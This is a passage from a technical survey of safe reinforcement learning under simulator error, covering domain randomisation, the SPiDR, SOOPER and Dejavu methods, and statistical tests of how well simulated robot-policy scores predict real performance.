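The friction value is a wrong parameter. The model has the right form, and one corrected number would make it accurate.

Missing physics is harder to repair. Suppose the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the model has no such delay. From 20 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 31.5 m to stop, but the model predicts 25.5 m. The engineer could make the model match by lowering its friction coefficient to 0.65. But at 10 m/s the adjusted model predicts 7.9 m, and the real car needs 9.4 m. A range of parameter values can cover part of an effect that the equations leave out, but rarely all of it.

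Varying the friction in a prior model cannot make up for an agent that the model leaves out. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, a car doing 20 m/s hits them at 9.3 m/s even on a dry road with perfect brakes. To be safe, the policy has to slow down before a pedestrian is visible, and it can learn to do so only if pedestrians sometimes appear in training.

The fourth source of error is the policy's own behaviour. Training rewards speed, so the policy learns to brake as close to the obstacle as the model allows. A cautious policy that brakes at 70 m would be safe on both roads, even with the same wrong friction value in its model.

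### Domain randomisation

The usual protection against wrong parameters is domain randomisation. Each simulated run uses random values for the uncertain parameters, drawn from a range the engineer considers plausible, and the policy has to perform well without being given those values. Sisask and colleagues used a simple form of it when they varied each car's response to steering and acceleration.

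With a cost limit, the standard version maximises the average reward over all the randomised models while keeping the average cost within $\ell$. A policy can meet this limit and still be unsafe on the real system. Suppose friction is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 0.8, a collision costs 1, and the limit is 0.1. A policy that brakes 38.5 m from the obstacle stops in time whenever friction is above 0.53. This is true of 90% of the models, so the average cost is 0.1 and the policy meets the limit. But the real road has only one friction value, and if it is 0.52, the car hits the obstacle on every run and the true expected cost is 1.

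In an example from As and colleagues, all the randomised models have the same error, so averaging over them is not the problem. Either of two actions may lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. In every simulated model, the probability of reaching that state is 51% for the bolder action and 50% for the other. In reality, both probabilities are one percentage point higher. If the cost limit corresponds to a probability of 51%, training picks the bolder action, which just meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. The other action would have been safe. The same construction works for any error up to 25 percentage points, however the engineer weights the models.

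Widening the range doesn't necessarily help either. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car on a simple bicycle model and tested them on a model with tyre forces. They widened the range of the throttle parameter, which determines how fast the car can go, in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies violated the cost limit with every range. One likely reason is that the training models all lacked tyre forces, and changing the throttle parameter can't add them. The wider range also added slow cars, which may have kept the average cost low during training.

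### SPiDR: a charge for disagreement

As and colleagues designed SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") to correct this weakness with a small change to ordinary domain randomisation. At every simulated step:

1. One randomised model computes the next state, as usual.
2. Another $n$ randomised models predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of these predictions for each state variable and adds the variances up.
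4. It adds a multiple of this sum to the cost.

The policy therefore trains with the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th state variable in the $i$-th model's prediction. Any standard algorithm for constrained problems can do the rest.

In the braking example, a car that brakes as hard as it can for 0.1 seconds loses 0.49 m/s at a friction of 0.5 and 0.78 m/s at 0.8. The models' predictions differ, so full braking is penalized. If the car instead brakes at 4 m/s², all the models predict a loss of 0.4 m/s, because even a friction of 0.5 allows braking that hard. The penalty thus trains the policy to start early and brake gently, which is sensible on a road of unknown grip. However, the sum mixes units, so the engineer has to scale the state variables sensibly. Expressing positions in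 centimetres instead of metres, for example, would multiply their contribution to the sum by 10,000.

The safety guarantee builds on the bound by As and colleagues given earlier, in which the true cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term for model error. If the charge is at least as large as that term for every state and action, a policy that keeps the charged cost within the limit in simulation also keeps the true cost within it. The charge therefore has to satisfy

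$$\lambda\,v(s,a)\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi}W\big(\hat P_\xi(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat P_\xi$ is the model with parameters $\xi$ and $W$ is again the Wasserstein distance. Nobody can check this inequality without data from the target system. As and colleagues instead prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi W\ \le\ C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n.$$

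The last two terms shrink as the number of models $n$ grows, but $C_2\varepsilon$ does not, because $\varepsilon$ measures how far reality is from the randomised models taken together. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This divergence is infinite if the target system can reach a state to which the randomised models give zero probability. For example, suppose the car has no random disturbances and the models use friction values between 0.5 and 0.8. If the real friction is 0.3, full braking for 0.1 seconds reduces the car's speed by 0.29 m/s, which none of the models predicts.

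The proof also assumes that the predictions spread by at least a fixed minimum for every state and action. Real systems are noisy, so As and colleagues consider this assumption mild. But the proof depends on it, because a large enough $\lambda$ can cover the remaining terms everywhere only if $v$ never falls to zero. Where noise causes most of the spread, the penalty is nearly the same for every action, and a constant penalty per step has the same effect as a lower cost limit.

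As and colleagues lowered the cost limit in simulation and tested the resulting policies on a real remote-controlled car. This reduced the car's cost, but not enough to meet the original limit, even when they set the simulation limit to zero. With a limit of zero, their training algorithm also failed to find a policy that met it in simulation. This is some evidence that where the penalty applies matters, not just how large it is.

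### How SPiDR performed

In simulation, As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks, with five training runs each. Five of the tasks changed parameters at test time that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole, the weight of a robot's torso or the friction of the floor. The sixth was the race car whose training model lacked tyre forces. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training on a single model both violated it in all of them. RAMU, an earlier method that also guards against model error, performed about as well as SPiDR on the five tasks with changed parameters, but only SPiDR met the limit on the race car.

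These tests therefore cover wrong parameters and one case of missing physics, but not missing agents. The race car test is the most informative because its mismatch involved more than a parameter the engineer forgot to randomise. As and colleagues also compared the penalty with the actual difference between test and training costs. The penalty was larger in every task, though only slightly for a walking humanoid. In the three walking and running tasks where they varied the number of models, $n$, eight were enough for SPiDR to meet the limit, and using 32 slowed training only slightly.

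They then transferred policies from simulation to two real robots. One was the remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area. The cost of hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted more. They ran five trials of each policy. SPiDR and ordinary domain randomisation had both met the cost limit in simulation, but on the real car SPiDR still met it while domain randomisation exceeded it by a wide margin. SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal.

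The other robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged machine that had to follow speed and direction commands. It incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, since extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. SPiDR again met the cost limit, which domain randomisation did not, and it completed every trial without a fall. RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is not entirely fair, because RAMU trained on one model and SPiDR on many. For a single policy, ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

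As et al. call the transfer "zero-shot" because the policy needs no data from the target system, but choosing $\lambda$ does require some. They recommend estimating $v$ in simulation, setting $\lambda$ so that the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost, and then lowering it step by step on the real robot until the measured cost approaches the limit. This order is sensible because the most cautious policy runs first. But if even the largest $\lambda$ is too small, the first run on the real robot will be unsafe, and this can't be detected in simulation beforehand.

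### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

SPiDR finishes training in the simulator, so its policy never recovers the performance it gives up because of uncertainty. SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, lets the policy keep learning on the target system. It needs a baseline policy that is already known to be safe on that system, even if it performs poorly, and SPiDR can supply one.

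SOOPER also learns a world model from the data it collects. Like Dyna-SAuR's model, it is an ensemble of neural networks, and the spread of their predictions, $\sigma_n$, gives the uncertainty after $n$ episodes. From this model, SOOPER estimates what would happen if the car took a proposed action $a$ now and the baseline policy drove from then on:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big],\qquad s_0=s,\;a_0=a.$$

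This is a pessimistic estimate of future cost, since each uncertain step adds to it. The learning policy may act at step $t$ only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<\ell.$$

Otherwise the baseline policy acts. The first term is the cost so far in this run. With a limit of 5, $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of 2 after 50 steps, the learning policy may act if $Q_n$ is below 4.96. If the model predicts a cost of 3 and the uncertainty adds 1.5, $Q_n$ is 4.5 and the learning policy keeps control. If the uncertainty adds 2.5, $Q_n$ is 5.5 and the baseline policy takes over.

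A safety filter corrects single actions and needs no second policy. SOOPER's rule, by contrast, checks whether a baseline policy could still finish the run within the safety-cost budget after the proposed action. The rule also lets the learning policy use any part of the budget that the baseline policy would leave unused, so the learning policy can try actions that the baseline policy avoids, some of which may well incur safety costs.

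The learning policy trains inside the world model, where crashes do no harm. Whenever the rule would hand control to the baseline policy, the simulated run ends and the learning policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. The learning policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more than that. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the policy kept incurring high costs in the two tasks they report, because it got no signal that it was triggering the baseline policy. An added reward for visiting uncertain states makes the policy collect data that improve the model. As the uncertainty falls, so does $Q_n$, and the rule allows more of the learning policy's actions.

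### What SOOPER's guarantee requires

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that, if the dynamics are smooth enough, the average gap between the reward earned and the best safe policy's reward shrinks towards zero over many episodes.

Two of the assumptions matter most. First, the uncertainty must be calibrated, meaning that for every state and action, the true next state (before random noise) lies within $\beta\sigma_n$ of the prediction, where $\beta$ is known. Second, the baseline policy, which serves as the fallback, must meet the cost limit for every model that is plausible before learning starts. In the braking example, a policy that brakes at 41 m satisfies the second assumption if the plausible friction values run from 0.5 to 0.8. If the road's real friction is 0.3, the first assumption has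 failed, and even the fallback policy crashes.

The theorem also prescribes the size of the penalty,

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the system's noise, and $\bar C$ a constant that is at least the maximum cost per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $d=6$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\bar C=1$, this gives about 68,000. An uncertainty of one thousandth per step would then add 68 to the cost of each step, and the baseline policy would almost always be in control. In practice $\lambda$ is a setting to tune, as it is in SPiDR. Wendl and colleagues varied it for a cart that swings up a pole and found that larger values made violations rarer, while smaller ones gave more reward.

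There is also no proof that their networks are calibrated. The evidence that the spread measures uncertainty well enough is that the experiments stayed safe.

### Learning on the target system without exceeding the limit

In the main mismatch experiments, Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the baseline policies on models with altered dynamics. SOOPER and several other methods then started from these policies and learned on the "true" dynamics of five simulated tasks. They recorded the highest cost at any point in training, a stricter test than the cost of the final policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks. In each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. However, the costs are averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

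SOOPER also tolerated noise that its theory doesn't cover. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The baseline policies had never trained with such noise, but SOOPER still stayed within the limit and lost little reward. In another test, three baseline policies with different degrees of caution led to similar final performance, so a very cautious baseline policy apparently needn't reduce final performance.

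In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal and compared two fallbacks for SOOPER, its trained baseline policy and a hand-written policy that only braked. Both were safe, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking policy. The trained policy also led the robot towards the goal, where the useful data were.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the baseline policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. As in the SPiDR experiment, the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched a tyre and still met the limit.

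A second version replaced the simulator-trained baseline policy with one trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of real driving, and the reward again improved without violations. This version still depended on a simulator indirectly, because a policy trained in simulation had driven the car during those recordings.

For a team with a crude prior model, these results are more encouraging than SPiDR's alone. The baseline policy must be safe, but it can be slow and overcautious because data from the target system can recover much of the lost performance. If SPiDR's penalty was too small, SOOPER starts with an unsafe fallback and estimates its cost with a model that may not show the problem.

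### One constraint for every sampled model

SPiDR and SOOPER both turn uncertainty into an extra cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this can be too conservative. They instead draw $M$ complete models of the dynamics and require the policy to be safe in each one:

$$J_C(\pi,f^m)\le\ell-\Delta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M.$$

The margin $\Delta$ allows for the gap between the real system and the closest sampled model. This approach avoids the averaging problem of domain randomisation, because a policy can't make up for crashes in one model with safe driving in the others. It may also be less wasteful than a penalty, which adds up the uncertainty of every step as if each error made things worse. A sampled model instead has one consistent error, such as a friction of 0.5 throughout the run.

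The more friction values the policy trains on, the less likely it is that the real road is more slippery than all of them. If the policy trains on ten values drawn at random from 0.5 to 0.8, and the road's friction is drawn the same way, that chance is 1 in 11.

For general dynamics, Vignola and colleagues draw the models from a Gaussian process centred on the prior model. To have a model within a distance $\zeta$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

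$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d\,(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

$B$ limits how far the truth may be from the prior model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ gets smaller. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=2$ and a modest $\phi=1$, a system with four state variables needs about 490,000 models and one with six needs about 200 million.

The problem is harder still because the required closeness, $\zeta$, can be very small. The margin is $\Delta=\zeta\sqrt d\,T^2c_{\max}/\sigma$ for runs of $T$ steps. With $T=100$, $d=4$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, keeping $\Delta$ at 1 requires a $\zeta$ of $5\times10^{-7}$, or half a micrometre if the state is in metres. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice. A better prior model would reduce $B$ and so the number of samples. This is one of the few places in this theory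 where the value of an accurate prior model appears directly in the formula.

As data arrive, the method clips each sampled model to the range the data still allow, and the constraints become less restrictive. Unlike SOOPER, it requires each new policy to visit states whose total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This requirement has no effect if the policy that looks best already visits such states. If no safe policy can visit them, the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter much, and learning stops.

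In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed safe in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it in both tasks. A policy can be safe under the average of several plausible models but unsafe under some of them.

Vignola and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on a small race car, again at 60 commands per second. Because the car responded with delays, a single measurement didn't fully describe its state, so the policy received the last five. Training started from recorded real driving, and the car improved on its initial policy while staying within the limit. The average-only version had higher costs. With three repetitions, the experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't reliably measure how often it fails.

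### Identifying the real system after deployment

A policy that must be safe for every friction value has to drive on a dry road as if it might be icy. If it could identify the road surface, it could drive normally when the grip was good. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) combines this idea with a level of caution that changes during deployment.

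The policy trains in many randomised simulators. An encoder network summarises recorded transitions in a vector $z$, which the policy gets as an extra input. On the target system, the policy starts with little data, so its estimate of $z$ is poor. Its value networks estimate the whole distribution of costs rather than only the average, so the policy can give more weight to bad outcomes at first and become less cautious as the estimate of $z$ improves.

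The paper proves that some such input is necessary for good performance. Suppose two environments share a state in which the best actions differ, and choosing the wrong one loses at least $\delta$ in value. A policy that can't tell the environments apart then loses at least $\delta/2$ in one of them, however long it trains. The same applies to safety if the safe actions differ.

The encoder treats each transition as separate evidence and multiplies the resulting normal distributions together. Their variances combine as

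$$\frac{1}{\sigma_z^2}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},$$

so 100 equally informative transitions reduce the standard deviation to a tenth. This formula has no term for how much the transitions contradict each other. If half of them point to a dry road and the other half to ice, the result is a confident estimate in between. On a target system unlike any of the simulators, a small $\sigma_z$ is therefore no proof that $z$ describes the system well.

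The policy should also stay cautious until it has had experience that would have revealed the danger, however many steps that takes. Steady driving on a straight road would not reveal it.

### When every model agrees

Methods that use a penalty, a handover rule or a set of sampled models all rely on plausible models disagreeing where they might be wrong, but sometimes the models agree there. For example, SPiDR's penalty encourages a policy that brakes gently, at 4 m/s², starting 50 m before the obstacle. All models with a friction from 0.5 to 0.8 predict the same stop, so the variance is zero and so is the penalty, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the friction is actually 0.3, the tyres can provide only 2.9 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at 10.3 m/s.

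The car could detect after the first tenth of a second that it is slowing down less than every model predicted. But by then it is too late, because the car needs 68 m to stop and has less than 50 m.

The same failure occurs when all the models omit an agent. If none of them includes a pedestrian, for example, they all predict that the road ahead is clear. Disagreement between the models measures only the uncertainty that the engineer or the data put into them, and the target system may differ from them in other ways. Tests with data from the target system before deployment can catch some of these cases.

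The obvious remedy is a wider uncertainty set, the collection of models among which the true one is supposed to lie. It becomes expensive quickly. The following figures are for a car that approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes steadily, as gently as the lowest friction in its set requires:

| Lowest friction in the set | Braking starts at | Time lost per stop on a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 m | none |
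| 0.5 | 41 m | 0.8 s |
| 0.3 | 68 m | 2.1 s |
| 0.1 | 204 m | 8.9 s |

If the driver can see only 41 m ahead, a set that extends to a friction coefficient of 0.1 limits the speed to about 32 km/h on all roads, even dry ones. With a still wider set, there may be no policy that does the job and meets the cost limit in every model. As and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, and note that otherwise one has to improve the simulator or learn safely on the real system. A wide set can also keep the policy away from states that are safe and rewarding but uncertain in simulation.

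Learning on the target system allows the car to be less cautious, because it has to assume the worst only until it has measured the friction. Braking firmly for a moment at 70 m shows whether the car is on snow, and if it isn't, the car can wait before braking again. The test is safe because the cautious policy would have braked early anyway. But it measures only the road under the wheels. If the asphalt turns to ice 30 m before the obstacle, a policy that relies on this measurement will brake too late.

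## Testing a policy before deployment when the simulator is not trusted

The methods in the last section don't help when every model shares the same mistake, so a policy needs a test before it controls the target system. Teams usually run this test in a simulator too, and it generally needs a higher-fidelity simulator than training did. Training can tolerate simulator errors that don't change what the policy learns to do, but those same errors can still change the test result.

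The kinematic simulator in which Spot learned to navigate can't test whether Spot falls over. A policy may also have adapted to the errors of its training simulator, and testing it in the same simulator can't reveal this. This happened in the ultrasound experiments by Qian and colleagues, where some policies performed perfectly in simulation but often failed on the robot.

The fidelity a test needs depends on the decision. A simulator that overestimates every policy's failure rate by a factor of two can still show which policy fails least often, but checking whether a policy meets a limit on failures requires an accurate failure rate.

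### How closely simulated scores follow real ones

Most of the evidence comes from robot arms. Researchers run several policies in simulation and on a real robot, then compute the Pearson correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores. If the real scores plotted against the simulated scores lie on a rising straight line, $r$ is 1, even if all the simulated scores are too high.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of six real scenes from short videos and used them to test vision-language-action models on tasks such as stacking blocks and moving a cup. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one. On LIBERO, a widely used hand-built benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

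They then degraded the rendering by using conventional ray tracing, removing the background textures, or removing all textures. Every version gave a reasonable correlation, but the most realistic one gave the best. Before these tests, they had briefly trained each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes to adapt it to simulated images. Without this training, even the realistic version was too unreliable for ranking policies. The training also made each tested network slightly different from the original.

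To separate the effects of images and dynamics, Jain and colleagues simulated one at a time. The policy's performance did not drop when it saw real images and the arm followed simulated movements, but it dropped by about 25% with simulated images and real movements. This agrees with what Jin and colleagues found for training, but the experiment covers only one policy and three tasks, none of which depends much on exact forces. Jain and colleagues say that their system doesn't entirely replace real tests.

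Other results also suggest that the correlation depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.84 once precision tasks are included. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) reports an average of 0.92 using a simulator that reproduces shadows and the highlights on shiny materials. These figures don't show which simulator is better. Correlations from different studies can't be compared directly because the tasks, policies and scoring rules differ (*Tacinf*, 2026).

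*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by running the same five policies in three simulators and on a real robot. The tests changed the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves:

| Where the policies ran | Rank correlation with the real robot | Pearson correlation | Most damaging change |
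|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | unfamiliar objects |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | layout |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | layout (unfamiliar objects not tested) |
| Real robot | | | unfamiliar objects |

The simulator that ranked the policies most accurately also came closest to their real pattern of weaknesses. This pattern may be more useful for safety than the ranking because it shows which situations to keep the robot out of.

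The paper concludes, from indirect evidence, that a simulator's fidelity determines how well it ranks policies. In one REALM task, the researchers replaced a banana with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. They infer that small differences between simulated and real objects can't explain why some simulators rank policies badly, so the cause must be the simulators themselves. But the three simulators differ in many ways, and nobody varied the fidelity of any one of them. There were also only five policies, so a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more in about 12% of comparisons.

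*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim more directly with two simulated copies of the same two-armed robot station. One used measured object sizes and estimates of each object's mass and friction. The other used sizes judged by eye and the physics engine's default values, and its collision shapes filled in hollow objects such as bowls. Two policies performed five tasks in both copies and on the real robot. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.90 for the measured copy and 0.51 for the default copy, but with only ten pairs of task and policy, this difference could be due to chance. The average score error was 7.0 percentage points for the measured copy and 17.5 for the default one, and this difference is more certain.

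These results support the view that fidelity matters in testing, though they don't show whether the geometry, the physics or the background made the difference. The authors' employer developed the better method and paid for the real trials, but an outside company ran and graded them.

Even the better copy is far too inaccurate to check a strict cost limit. If the limit allows collisions in 1% of runs, a test that is typically wrong by 7 percentage points can't distinguish a policy that meets the limit from one that collides in 8% of runs.

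Testing on more varied scenes is an alternative to increasing fidelity. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) argues that when a team keeps adjusting a policy to raise its simulated score, even small differences from reality can mislead the team. It therefore tests policies on many randomly generated scenes, which makes it harder to overfit to the details of one replica. This approach trades realism for variety, as the light driving simulators do, and has the same limitations.

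Learned world models may eventually reduce the effort of testing, but the results so far conflict. Jain and colleagues found that a video model often generated false events when the robot arm touched an object, and so ranked policies wrongly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between predicted and real performance on four tasks with a different learned model, although the model's scores were biased. The tests started from situations like those in the model's training data, which probably made prediction easier.

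### Correcting the simulator with paired runs

A team can measure a simulator's bias by running the same scenes in simulation and on the target system. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine $N$ simulated runs with $n$ paired ones:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the real result in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. Suppose a policy collides in 4% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further scenes, it collides three times in reality and once in simulation. The correction is then 4 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 8%. The method also calculates a confidence interval, which is valid however inaccurate the simulator is.

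However, an inaccurate simulator widens the interval. When real and simulated results have equal variance, the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real results only if real and simulated results are correlated above 0.5 across scenes. A simulator can predict each policy's average score well and still not meet this condition if it doesn't predict *which* runs will go wrong. In experiments with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials. In another example, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation didn't reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) later applied the same kind of correction to fine manipulation.

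### A curve of the simulator's errors

An average correction can hide a few scenes in which the simulator is badly wrong. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how the error is distributed over all scenes. Applied to collisions, their method would work as follows:

1. Draw scenes at random and run the policy several times in each, both in the simulator and on the target system.
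2. For each scene, calculate the range of true collision rates that are compatible with the real runs. Find the rate in this range that disagrees most with the simulator, and record the difference.
3. Sort the recorded differences. The value that 90% of them don't exceed is the 90% quantile, and the quantiles for all percentages form the curve.

Suppose there is one collision in 20 real runs of a scene and none in the simulator. The observed difference is 0.05, but step 2 records 0.18 because the true collision rate could be that high (at 90% confidence). Each range can miss the true rate, so the curve has to be read at a quantile slightly above $\tau$. If the ranges have a confidence level of $\gamma$, the quantile at $\gamma\tau+(1-\gamma)$ bounds the error in a share $\tau$ of new scenes. For $\gamma=\tau=0.9$, this is the 91% quantile.

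A low, flat curve means the simulator is reliable nearly everywhere, while a steep rise at the end means it is badly wrong in a few scenes. The conditional value at risk summarises this end of the curve as the average error over the worst 5% of scenes. The user also chooses how to measure the error. The theorem allows counting only the amount by which the simulator understates the collision rate, which makes sense for safety.

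The method needs a lot of data. In their main demonstration, Lin and colleagues compared people's answers to 235 survey questions with answers simulated by language models. Even with that many questions, the guarantee covers a share of cases about 10 percentage points below the nominal share, so it doesn't cover the worst tenth of cases, which matter most for safety. The bounds were also very loose with 50 human answers per question and became much tighter with 500. Few robot teams could carry out 500 real runs in each of 235 scenes. The theory also assumes that the scenes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and doesn't yet cover simulators with dependence over time. A driving test would have to reduce each run to a single outcome, such as whether there was a collision.

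### Judging a candidate on the baseline policy's data

Both of these methods require real runs of the new policy, called the candidate, before anyone knows whether it is safe. Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) avoids this by judging the candidate only on recorded runs of a safe baseline policy on the target system.

Importance weighting estimates a candidate policy's collision rate from data recorded under a baseline policy. Suppose the baseline reaches a junction 1,000 times, pulls out immediately in 10% of cases and waits in the rest. Of the 100 times it pulls out, five end in a collision. A candidate that would pull out half the time is five times as likely to take this action, so each collision counts five times. The estimate for the candidate is $5\times5/1000=2.5\%$, which is correct, because it would pull out in 50% of cases and collide in 5% of those.

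Over many steps, the weights multiply. Write $\pi_b$ for the baseline policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the candidate. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which depend on the target system. Dividing the candidate's probability of a run by the baseline policy's cancels the transition probabilities, even though nobody knows them. This leaves

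$$w_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma_c^t\,w_t\,c_t\Big].$$

This formula doesn't use a simulator, so simulator errors can't bias the result. The same test could be used for a candidate trained on a kinematic bicycle model and for one trained in the best simulator available. But the baseline policy has to choose its actions with some randomness, and the team has to know the probability of each action it chose. Recordings of a human driver don't include these probabilities, and a controller that always takes the same action in a given situation provides no data on the alternatives.

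### A bound that stays valid however often one looks

The weighted average is only an estimate, so Dejavu calculates an upper bound on the candidate's cost and releases the candidate once this bound falls below the limit. Data from the target system are expensive, so testers would like to check the bound after every batch and stop as soon as possible. An ordinary 95% bound is unsuitable for repeated checks because each check gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck, and the overall chance of releasing an unsafe candidate can far exceed 5%.

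Dejavu uses a bound that allows for any number of checks, based on an imaginary series of bets. Pick a possible average cost $m$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and start with a capital of 1. After each run with scaled, weighted cost $Y$, the capital changes to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_n$ depends only on earlier runs. The capital grows when the cost is below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A capital of $1/\alpha$ is therefore strong evidence that the true average is below $m$. The upper bound is the highest value of $m$ that the bets have not yet ruled out.

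The test can require a lot of data even for a candidate that never incurs a cost. In one of the benchmarks below, the first test uses $\alpha=0.01875$, so the capital has to reach 53. With the paper's settings, each cost-free run increases the capital by at most 0.94%, so the test needs about 430 such runs of 1,000 steps each. With a cost limit ten times lower, it would need roughly ten times as many.

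The simulator's quality matters only through the candidates it produces. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates whose true costs are close to the limit or above it. An unsafe candidate will probably fail however much data the team collects, and a safe one just below the limit needs a lot of data to pass. When random variation is the main source of error, halving a candidate's distance from the limit roughly quadruples the data needed.

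### Spreading the allowed error over endless updates

A team that keeps improving its policy will run many tests. If each one had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe candidate, such an approval would become likely after a few dozen. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total error $\alpha$ for all future tests together, 7.5% in their experiments, and divide it into ever smaller shares:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{\alpha}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{12}+\dots+\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}+\dots=\alpha.$$

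Each new baseline policy receives the next share, and part of that share stays in reserve for further candidates if the first one fails. The shares shrink from 3.75% for the first to about 0.0007% for the hundredth. But the data needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so the hundredth share would require about 3.6 times as much data as the first.

Two refinements further reduce the data needed. After a failure, the next candidate can be tested on the data already recorded, since the baseline policy hasn't changed. After a success, the test's allowed error carries over to the next test. This is valid because approving a safe candidate uses up none of the allowance, and if the approved candidate is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and the proof has counted that failure. Over consecutive successes, the error allowed per test settles at about 4.8% instead of shrinking towards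 zero.

The experiments also allow a 2.5% chance that the initial baseline policy is unsafe. In total, there is at most a 10% chance that any policy ever released exceeds the cost limit.

### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. A second simulation stood in for the target system, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic about it:

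| Task | Each step costs 1 if | Cost limit | Examples of what the simulator got wrong | Target-system steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | a running robot exceeds 3.21 m/s | 5 | real motors 10–30% stronger | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | a robot enters a hazard | 8 | stronger motors, one-step delay missing | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | the agent is on an icy tile | 1.4 | moves succeed 50% of the time, not 30–40% | 0.80 million |

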